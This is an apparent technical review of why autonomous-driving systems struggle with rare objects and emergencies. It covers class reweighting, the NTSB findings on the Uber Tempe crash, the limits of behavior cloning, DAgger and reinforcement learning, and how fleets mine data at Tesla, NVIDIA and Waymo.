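More recent detectors use models trained on data from outside driving. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects in an image from a text description. OWLv2 was trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs, so it can often find a stroller without any labeled examples from driving data. FOMO-3D uses a separate model to estimate each pixel's distance, converts OWLv2's two-dimensional boxes into three-dimensional ones, and combines them with lidar detections. *SemLT3D* (2026), which introduces another detector, lists FOMO-3D's score on rare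 classes as 27.6.

| Detector | Common | Medium | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (camera only) | 39.0 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| CenterPoint with broader labels | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| CenterPoint with broader labels and camera filter | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| FOMO-3D (camera and lidar) | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 | 54.6 |

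In a 2026 revision of their paper, Ma and colleagues report a slightly higher overall score of 57.0. They train a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and merge the results, so the camera detector can learn from large image collections that have no matching lidar data. Having both sensors is not enough, since CCF, a recent detector that combines camera and lidar in a single network, scores 79.8 on common classes but only 9.2 on rare ones. For cars without lidar, SemLT3D uses a vision-language model as a teacher during training, which added 6.0 points on medium classes and 2.8 on rare ones.

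FOMO-3D scores 3.5 points higher than plain CenterPoint on common classes and 24.1 points higher on rare ones. Most of the improvement on rare classes seems to come from extra information rather than from reweighting the same few examples. Even so, FOMO-3D's score on rare classes is only about a third of its score on common ones.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well a commercial robotaxi recognizes a stroller, since nuScenes contains only 5.5 hours of driving and companies have far more. Detection is also only one part of safe driving. Peri and colleagues point out that an adult usually pushes the stroller, so detecting the adult might be enough to avoid the stroller, unless it is unattended.

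### Unusual members of a common class

Class weights can't help with an unusual object that has a common label. Caesar and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists only four classes for Waymo's public dataset. With so few classes, an ordinary hatchback and a truck with a strange load can both be labeled "vehicle", and any weight on that class applies equally to both.

In a Waymo study, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) look for unusual objects without relying on labels. A detector represents each object as a list of numbers, called its features, and similar objects have similar features. The researchers fit a flow model to these features. The model learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one, which lets them calculate how densely packed the data are around any object. A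 vehicle with an irregular shape sits in a sparser region than a hatchback does, so it gets a higher rareness score.

The method then selects rare objects for people to label, taking the cost of labeling into account, and adds them to the training data. Jiang and colleagues report a 30.97% improvement on rare objects, along with better performance overall. This is a different remedy from reweighting, because the detector gets new examples. (Developers can also search fleet logs for rare objects by description, and *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses a vision-language model to select them.)

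### Why reweighting can disappoint

The most basic limit of reweighting is that it adds no information. If the 49 ambulance boxes show only two ambulances, a network can lower its loss by memorizing those two, and a weight of 205 pushes it harder to do so. Peri and colleagues found that separate output networks for each class easily overfit to the rare ones, so they switched to a shared network. Yang and colleagues say that resampling and reweighting have had limited success and often reduce accuracy on common classes. New examples are more useful than repeated ones, and the gains Zheng and colleagues saw on uncommon maneuvers came from new recordings.

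Reweighting also causes false alarms. Suppose that an object has a 1% chance of being an ambulance and a 99% chance of being an ordinary van. If training gives ambulances 205 times the weight of vans, the probability that minimizes the weighted loss is:

(205 × 0.01) / (205 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 67%

The detector would then report an ambulance and be wrong 99 times out of 100. That could still be the right choice if missing an ambulance were 205 times as bad as a false alarm, but this weight came from counting boxes, not from comparing the harm of the two errors. Peri and colleagues observed the same problem with resampling, which makes the network overestimate how common rare objects are.

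A possible fix is to stop resampling near the end of training, so that the network finishes on the real class frequencies. With the lidar detector CenterPoint, stopping resampling for the last 5 of 20 passes through the data raised the rare-class score from 4.3 to 7.4 but lowered the common-class score from 77.1 to 73.8. With PointPillars, another lidar detector, both scores fell.

Reweighting also increases the effect of label errors. If annotators mistook one van for an ambulance throughout a scene, they would add about 40 false boxes to the 49 real ones, and each would carry the full ambulance weight. Focal loss has a similar weakness because a wrong label looks like a hard example. If the network correctly gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01, the focal loss is 4.5, about 4,300 times the loss for the well-recognized car in the earlier example. Careful checking helps but takes a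 lot of work. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuScenes team found missing annotations by watching videos of every scene, after the annotation company had already done several rounds of checks.

Loss weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on several classification tasks with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough further training, most of the weighted networks behaved just like unweighted ones.

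A short calculation shows how this can happen. Once a network classifies an example correctly with some confidence, its loss is roughly e^(−*m*), where *m* is the margin by which the score for the correct label exceeds the score for the wrong one. Multiplying the loss by a weight *w* gives:

*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This is a big change when margins are around 3, but if the network can classify every training example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a similar explanation formally.

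Developers can stop training early, while the weights still matter. They can also use L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters that limits how far the margins grow. Byrd and Lipton found that this restores some of the weights' effect, but how much depends on the strength of the penalty, so it is hard to predict what a given weight will do. Dropout, another common form of regularization, didn't restore the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still influence how well a network handles new data when training lasts for a limited number of steps, as all real training does.

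In 2019, Cao and colleagues proposed a more direct solution, a loss that sets wider margins for rarer classes. The margin is proportional to *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of training examples in the class. With the nuScenes counts, an ambulance's margin would be about ten times as wide as a car's.

Byrd and Lipton's result also probably applies less to planning than to classifying objects. The result depends on the network fitting all its training examples, and a policy that imitates human drivers can't do this when two drivers respond differently to the same scene. Its loss stays above zero, so the weights continue to affect what it learns. Greater accuracy on rare situations may, however, mean lower accuracy on common ones.

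### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

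| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighboring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighboring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighboring lane |
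| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

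Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

A shortage of training examples of people walking bicycles across roads at night may partly explain the unstable classifications. But people crossing away from crosswalks were not rare. Operators told investigators that they saw this routinely, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Discarding tracking history and leaving out jaywalking were design choices that reweighting the classifier's loss would not have changed.

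The car also had enough time to stop. When it first detected her, it was about 107 meters away and traveling at 44 mph. Braking within the software's limits, it could have stopped in about 40 meters.

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within those limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, since it did not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

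Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfectly working sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her phone distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

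After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, to treat jaywalking as a possible goal, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from the new design.

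## Why does copying human drivers teach so little about emergencies?

A detector learns from labels such as "stroller" and "ambulance". In behavior cloning, the planner's label is whatever the human driver did next. The training data are pairs (*o*, *a*), where *o* is what the sensors recorded at one moment and *a* is the driver's action. Training searches for the policy *π* that minimizes the loss *ℓ*, added up over all *n* pairs:

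*ℓ*(*π*(*o*₁), *a*₁) + *ℓ*(*π*(*o*₂), *a*₂) + … + *ℓ*(*π*(*o*ₙ), *a*ₙ)

The formula treats each moment as a separate exercise, although on a real road every action changes what the sensors record next.

Copying human drivers teaches a policy little about emergencies for four reasons. Competent drivers avoid emergencies, so the recordings contain few of them. When drivers do meet one, they often react late or badly. The policy's own small errors carry the car into situations that no recorded driver was in. The policy also learns shortcuts that work only in ordinary traffic.

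### From ALVINN to NVIDIA

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a first version that learned from 1,200 simulated images of roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned to reproduce a human driver's steering during five minutes of driving at about 4 mph. It could then drive on similar roads at up to 20 mph.

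Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA revived the idea in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), using about 72 hours of driving and a much larger network. They trained the network to minimize the squared difference between its steering and the human driver's. On a typical trip in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human intervention lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator tests, the driver intervened about once every five minutes. The team trained only on frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, which would exclude most swerves around obstacles.

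### Few emergencies and imperfect reactions

Emergencies are rare in driving data partly because the drivers are good. A careful driver slows down before passing a row of parked cars, so the recording shows a slight, early drop in speed and no hard braking. Hiring better drivers makes hard braking even rarer. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo policy trained on about 60 days of continuous driving without a collision, so the policy could copy what drivers did to avoid crashes but had no examples of the crashes themselves.

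Behavior cloning also copies the delay when a driver reacts late. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters, using recordings of people taking control from the driving software. These reactions are probably later than usual, because the person first has to notice that the software isn't responding. In closed-loop tests on five kinds of difficult scenario, the original policy succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and refining them before training more than doubled the gain, to reach 81.60%.

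### How small errors compound

Suppose that a policy makes *T* decisions on a drive and that each decision can add a cost between 0 and 1. Let *J*(*π*) be the policy's expected total cost and *J*(*π**) the human expert's. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved this bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate:

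*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π**) + *T*²*ε*

The policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, so the probability of making one is at most *Tε*. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where the training data contain no examples, so the policy can go wrong at every remaining step, up to *T* steps in all. Multiplying *Tε* by *T* gives the square.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. If its error rate *ε* is one in 10,000, the expected extra loss over those ten seconds is 0.01 when each mistake affects only one step. In the worst case, where one mistake leads to many more, it is 1. A policy can therefore create emergencies that no recorded driver had to correct, such as a drift toward parked cars.

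Theorists disagree about how much of this is inherent in copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the extra error can grow in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, instead of *T*². This result requires training with the logarithmic loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a policy flexible enough to match that expert. Human drivers are less consistent, and the error can again grow with *T*² when the expert acts partly at random. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions, such as steering, the error can grow exponentially with *T* when the expert and policy are simple, although widely spread expert data can prevent this.

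### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also match the driver's actions by relying on the wrong cues. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and the network relied heavily on the ditch because the edges of the road were hard to make out. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it, and each extra input is another thing the policy could wrongly rely on. Bansal and colleagues describe a policy that receives the car's own recent motion. In the recordings, a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so the policy can learn to continue slowing without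 using the sign. When the policy drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start slowing, so the car never stops at the sign. Bansal and colleagues addressed this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) measured a related failure that it calls the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a moment later. The policy therefore learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, and may fail to move off when the light turns green. The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In most tests, 10 hours gave the best results. The share of test drives that failed because the car stayed still rose with the amount of data.

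The policies also had trouble with other road users. With 10 hours of training data, the best one completed 97% of drives in an empty town and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 24% of drives in dense traffic. The policies reacted better to vehicles of common models and colors. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one policy that tended to hit other cars and another that often stopped for no reason, so the training data was not enough to determine when a policy would brake.

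The inertia problem persists in newer systems. *TakeAD* (2025) reports that its car tended to stay still after stopping, despite several rounds of corrective training. *Lao Siji* (2026) found that the plans of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, decay toward a stop in closed-loop simulation.

A policy could achieve a low loss by braking whenever the car ahead brakes, because this reproduces much of what people do in traffic. It would not need to learn what the other driver is braking for. This shortcut could be more dangerous in an emergency. If the car ahead swerves around a stalled vehicle without braking, the policy has no cue to brake and the obstacle is directly in front of it.

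### When half the drivers swerve left

Even good recordings of an emergency can teach the wrong action if drivers respond in different ways. Suppose that a large object lies in the middle of the lane. Half the recorded drivers pass two meters to the left of its center and half pass two meters to the right. If the policy's sideways position is *x* meters, its average squared error is:

½(*x* + 2)² + ½(*x* − 2)² = *x*² + 4

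If half the drivers pass an object 2 meters to the left and half pass 2 meters to the right, a policy trained to minimize the squared error in position drives straight into the object. Its average loss there is 4, while passing safely on either side has a loss of 8. If 70% of the drivers go left, the loss is lowest 0.8 meters to the left, which is still not far enough to miss the object. Braking has the same problem. If half the drivers brake at 8 m/s² and the other half steer around the object without braking, the policy brakes at 4 m/s² and steers half as far as it needs to.

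The solution is to let the policy output several possibilities with a probability for each. It can then assign 50% to steering left and 50% to steering right, and any probability it assigns to driving straight on worsens its logarithmic loss. ALVINN already worked somewhat like this, with 30 output units for different steering directions. It steered toward the highest peak instead of averaging across all of them.

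ChauffeurNet outputs a heatmap of where the car might be at the next moment and picks the most probable point. It predicts each following point given the ones already chosen, so a path that starts to the left tends to continue left. Other policies output several complete paths, and training mainly adjusts the path closest to the recorded one. Recordings of drivers who went left therefore train a different path from recordings of drivers who went right.

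A policy that predicts several possible paths still has to commit to one. The original ALVINN sometimes output two very different steering directions at a fork, and it oscillated between them. Predicting several paths also can't make up for a swerve that is missing from the training data.

### Teaching a policy to recover

Engineers can counter compounding errors by adding examples of recovery. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more in which the van appeared off course, and labeled each one with the steering that would bring it back. Bojarski and colleagues did something similar with images from cameras mounted to the left and right of the central one. These images teach a car to return to the middle of its lane.

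Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space. DAgger lets the learner drive, then has a human expert label the correct steering for the situations it reached. With ordinary behavior cloning, extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

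DAgger also has a better guarantee, with an extra cost of roughly *uTε* instead of *T*²*ε*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. It is small in lane keeping, because a good driver soon corrects a slight drift, but large just before a collision, when even a perfect driver can't make up for braking too late. The guarantee is therefore weakest in emergencies, and in the worst case, where *u* is proportional to *T*, it is no better than the one for behavior cloning.

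On a real road, step 2 means letting an unreliable policy make mistakes in traffic, so recent versions mostly use simulation. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), fine-tuning a policy on more expert recordings moved its score on a benchmark of hard scenarios from 60.67 to 60.79. Five rounds of training that included corrections of the policy's own mistakes raised it to 83.52. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) also reports consistent gains on several benchmarks, but it assumes that nearby road users don't react to the car over short periods, which can make its forecasts wrong in close encounters.

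ChauffeurNet creates new training examples by altering recorded paths, so it needs no expert to answer questions. Bansal and colleagues moved the middle of each path by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which gave the policy artificial examples of both. The team added penalties for overlapping other objects or the area off the road, and switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to give those penalties more influence.

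They added these changes one at a time and tested each version in simulation on 20 variations of each scenario.

| Training method | Recovered from drifting out of the lane | Collided with a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Never | About half the time |
| With altered paths | At lower speeds (half the cases) | About half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | At lower speeds (half the cases) | About half the time |
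| Same, with imitation at half weight | Always | About half the time |
| Same, with imitation switched off at random | Always | 10% |

Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the car started too fast and too close. The final version did slightly worse behind a slow car than the version with half-weight imitation. In 2 of 20 cases, it tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. It also had a larger error than ordinary behavior cloning in open-loop tests, even though it drove far better.

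These are good results for recovering from the policy's own errors and for passing stationary objects. But none of the three scenarios involved another road user doing something unexpected, and the researchers thought that rare and highly interactive situations would need exploration in simulation.

### Adding a reward for safety

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning to behavior cloning at Waymo. Their policy maximizes:

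expected total reward + *λ* × log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The reward is a penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and *λ* sets how much weight imitation gets. Imitation and the reward both guide the policy where human examples are plentiful, but in unfamiliar situations the policy depends mostly on the reward.

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. A separate classifier estimated how likely each clip was to produce a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove it in simulation. The researchers used these estimates to report failures (collisions or leaving the road) by difficulty. They compared their policy with behavior cloning, reinforcement learning alone, and MGAIL, which trains in simulation to make its driving resemble human driving. The table gives results after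 training on the hardest 10% of clips.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all clips | Distance covered compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Behavior cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

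On the hardest 1% of clips, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than behavior cloning. Across all clips, it was no better than MGAIL, so an average over ordinary driving would have hidden its advantage in difficult situations.

Some of the benefit may have come from caution, since the combined policy covered less distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large increase in failures. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, which hurt the combined policy. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, another car drove into the policy's car because the policy's car was no longer where the recorded car had been.

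Clipping objects and leaving the road made up 24 of 40 sampled failures for MGAIL and 10 of 40 for the combined policy. The improvement seems to come largely from keeping more clearance, which is a different skill from reacting to a sudden hazard. The hardest 1% of ten-second clips also amounts to about one clip every 17 minutes of driving, which is not very rare.

The choice of training data mattered about as much as the reward. Behavior cloning on all the clips failed in 9.74% of the hardest 1% of clips. Training on only the hardest 10% cut the failure rate to 5.79%, but training on only the hardest 1% cut it to just 7.66%, probably because that left too little ordinary driving to learn from.

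### Do recent gains include emergencies?

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning is better suited to refining a policy than to teaching one to drive from scratch. Most of the reported gains from reinforcement learning are averages. *RAD* (2025) trained a policy in 3D reconstructions of real streets and reports one-third the collision rate of policies trained by imitation. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier models trained by imitation failed every route in a CARLA test of long drives, and that reinforcement learning improved its own models on every measure. Neither result measures evasive maneuvers separately.

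Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes in CARLA, gives a separate score for emergency braking. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) used it to test a method that scores possible speeds on collisions and traffic violations. The emergency-braking score rose by 46.7 points with the driving model UniAD but fell from 91.66 to 75.00 with TFv6, a stronger model.

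TFv6 learned by copying a rule-based expert that drives in the simulator. Its original score suggests that copying can teach emergency braking when the demonstrator brakes well and the simulator can stage enough emergencies. Human recordings meet neither condition. TakeAD, which used DAgger and then trained on preferences between better and worse actions, scored only 36.67% on emergency braking.

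There is less evidence on evasive steering. Bench2Drive has no separate category for sudden swerves, and its nearest category, overtaking, also includes planned maneuvers. *Improving While Deployed* illustrates better hazard avoidance with a car that brakes earlier for a pedestrian, at about 3.8 m/s². That is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop, so the gain came from acting sooner.

Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen behavior that the policy sometimes tries. In one common method, the policy proposes a group of paths for the same scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If all the paths score the same, the policy learns nothing from them. If a policy proposes a safe stop once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 paths contains one only about 3% of the time.

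*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested ReCogDrive, a driving model that had so far learned only by imitation, on 300 recorded scenes with inserted hazards. The model proposed 32 paths for each scene. Only 26.3% of these sets of paths gave any training signal, and only 1.3%, about four scenes, would have reinforced a safe path. The researchers therefore constructed the missing responses and trained the model to copy them.

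## How do developers find rare situations in fleet data?

A large fleet records many emergencies that a single careful driver would never meet, but developers have to find them among ordinary clips. Teslarati reports that Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 1.6 billion ten-second clips, so an event that occurs in one clip in a million would turn up about 1,600 times a day. Tesla can't upload and label all the clips. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary clips would still send back 1.6 million a day, or about 1,000 for every real event.

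### Tesla's data engine

Tesla calls its collection process the data engine. Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's AI work at the time, summed it up in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) as "you spin this data engine loop over and over". Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. Software in a customer's car flags a clip, and the car uploads it.
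2. Large neural networks on Tesla's servers label the clip, and people check and correct the labels.
3. Engineers add the clip to the training data and retrain the driving software's network.
4. Customers' cars run the new network in the background. Its mistakes there guide the next round of collection.

Tesla calls the background check in step 4 "shadow mode". The new network receives live sensor data but has no control over the car. According to Teslarati, the car logs when the software would have acted, and Tesla compares this with what the driver did.

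The labeling networks don't have to be fast enough to run in a car, and they can use images recorded after the moment they are labeling. They can use those later images to estimate another vehicle's speed, which a car has to do from past images alone. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out on the other side, the networks can link the two sightings.

A trigger is a rule that flags a clip. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how Tesla used triggers while training its cameras to replace radar. Over four months, the team developed more than 200 triggers (221, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed). Some flagged disagreements between two cameras or between the cameras and the radar. Others flagged particular scenes, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with objects on its roof. After seven rounds of the loop, Tesla had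 a million ten-second clips with 6 billion labeled objects.

Early versions of Tesla's network lost track of a truck when snow fell off it and hid it from the cameras. In *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a company presentation, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla's AI team said the team requested similar clips from the fleet and automatically labeled 10,000 of them within a week. The team repeated this for 200 conditions.

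A trigger can also be a small neural network. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla trained a model to detect partly hidden stop signs and sent it to the fleet, which returned tens of thousands of new examples.

By October 2025, Tesla had switched to a single end-to-end network, but it still used both kinds of trigger. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) adds that Tesla compares the model's predictions with what happened next, which needs no human label. The company uses the clips for testing as well as training, since a random sample would be mostly dull highway driving. As an example of the results, Elluswamy showed a Tesla braking at about 4 m/s² for a car spinning out of control, before that car hit a barrier and bounced back into the lane. One video can't show how reliably the software does this.

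Shadow mode is an open-loop test, so it can't show what the new network's own actions would have led to.

### What each way of choosing clips can miss

Hand-written triggers select only the situations an engineer thought to look for. They also select many easy cases. For example, a trigger for tunnel entrances will mostly select ones that cause no trouble.

Developers can use driver interventions to find problems they haven't defined in advance. If a driver takes over or brakes hard, something was probably wrong. But drivers also take over because the software is hesitant or annoying, and they don't intervene when they fail to notice a danger. Companies also get fewer of these clips as they remove drivers from their cars.

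Developers can find rare situations without input from a driver by comparing the outputs of two networks. Both networks process the same scene, and the software flags the clip if their outputs differ. This method fails when both networks make the same mistake. If neither was trained on examples of a fallen motorcyclist, both may miss the rider, and the software won't flag the clip because their outputs agree.

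Uncertainty scores flag clips in which a network spreads its probability over several answers. They miss confident errors, such as a network assigning 99% to "empty road" when a gray mattress lies on gray asphalt. They also tend to flag images too dark or blurred for even a person to label.

Text search is the newest of these methods. A vision-language model turns each clip and the text query into lists of numbers, and the search returns the clips whose numbers are closest to the query's. GM's *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* reports that the company can process tens of millions of items a day for less than $1 per million. Unlike a trigger, text search lets engineers search any old recordings the company kept for something nobody had in mind at the time.

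Simple queries such as "a red truck" work well. Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data* describes a harder query, in which a light turns green for vehicles and a pedestrian starts to cross too late. Many of the top results match only part of that description. This seriously limits searches for long-tail situations, where the danger often lies in a combination of ordinary things. Kognic sells data services, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of automatic search. But *RefAV* (2026), a study of searching driving logs in plain language, also argues that finding interactions between several road users over time poses special challenges.

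### An active-learning experiment at NVIDIA

In active learning, the model that needs training helps to choose which examples people should label. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, tested this at NVIDIA with a group of networks that had the same design but were trained separately. At each position in an image, every network gives a probability *p* that an object of a certain class is there. The uncertainty of one network is its entropy:

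*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

To separate disagreement from shared doubt, the researchers used mutual information:

score = *H*(average *p*) − average of *H*(*p*)

If two networks both give a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Both predictions are equally uncertain, perhaps because the image is too blurred for anyone to tell. If one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the score is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37, and a label would show which network is right. Each image's score is the highest value anywhere in it.

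Haussmann and colleagues started with 100,000 random images from a set of about 850,000 and added 200,000 in each of three rounds. They measured accuracy on cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights with a version of average precision.

| How they chose images | 300,000 images | 500,000 images | 700,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.7 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Active learning, new images only | 70.9 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
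| Active learning, repeats allowed | 70.8 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

Training on 300,000 chosen images gave a better result than training on all 850,000, which scored 69.0. With new images only, the advantage almost disappeared by 700,000 images, because by then the method had selected most of the set, including easy images.

The last version, which allowed repeats, used only 402,000 different images and performed best. Its bicycle score was 65.3, compared with 55.6 with the full set, though its car score was slightly lower. Repeating hard images is a form of reweighting, so reweighting can help when a dataset has enough different examples to repeat.

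The researchers then ran a more realistic test of detecting people and bicycles at night. Their system chose 19,000 of 2 million unlabeled night images, or about 1%, and human experts chose another 19,000 from the same pool. The table shows how much each set improved the detector.

| Test images | Class | Chosen by experts | Chosen by active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | Bicycle | +1.4% | +5.9% |
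| From both selections | Person | +0.7% | +3.3% |
| From the experts' selection only | Bicycle | +2.3% | +3.2% |
| From the experts' selection only | Person | +1.3% | +1.4% |

The gains in the upper rows are large partly because some of the test images came from the same active-learning selection as the training images. On the experts' images, active learning was still better for bicycles but about equal for people. This result is more modest but still useful, because the system chose its images automatically and both sets cost about the same to label.

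All the new detectors also scored about the same as the old one on the original test set. A developer who used only that test would have concluded that the night images made no difference.

### Waymo's difficulty scores

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) looked for clips that are hard to drive, rather than images that are hard to recognize, as NVIDIA's method does. Like Lu and colleagues, they worked at Waymo and used a small network to predict whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss in simulation. The network's training data included 5,600 clips with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without.

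They then used the network to score more than 5 million ten-second clips from over 14,000 hours of driving. In about half of a random sample of clips, Waymo's car was the only road user moving. The researchers divided the clips into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained the same imitation-based planner on different mixes of clips. In the table, a failure is a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route.

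| Training clips | Collisions | All failures | Distance covered compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 82% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79% |
| 10%, moving gradually toward harder clips | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80% |

The gradual version, called a curriculum, changes the mix of clips in a planned way during training. It began with equal weights for all ten groups and moved toward weights proportional to each group's average difficulty score, which was 0.573 for the hardest group and 0.013 for the easiest. By the end, a clip from the hardest group was about 40 times as likely to appear as one from the easiest.

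Bronstein and colleagues report that this curriculum cut collisions by 15% compared with training on all the data, while using a tenth of it. That reduction is fairly clear. They also report a 14% improvement in route following, with the rate of leaving the route falling from 1.38% to 1.19%, but both rates are uncertain enough that this difference may be chance.

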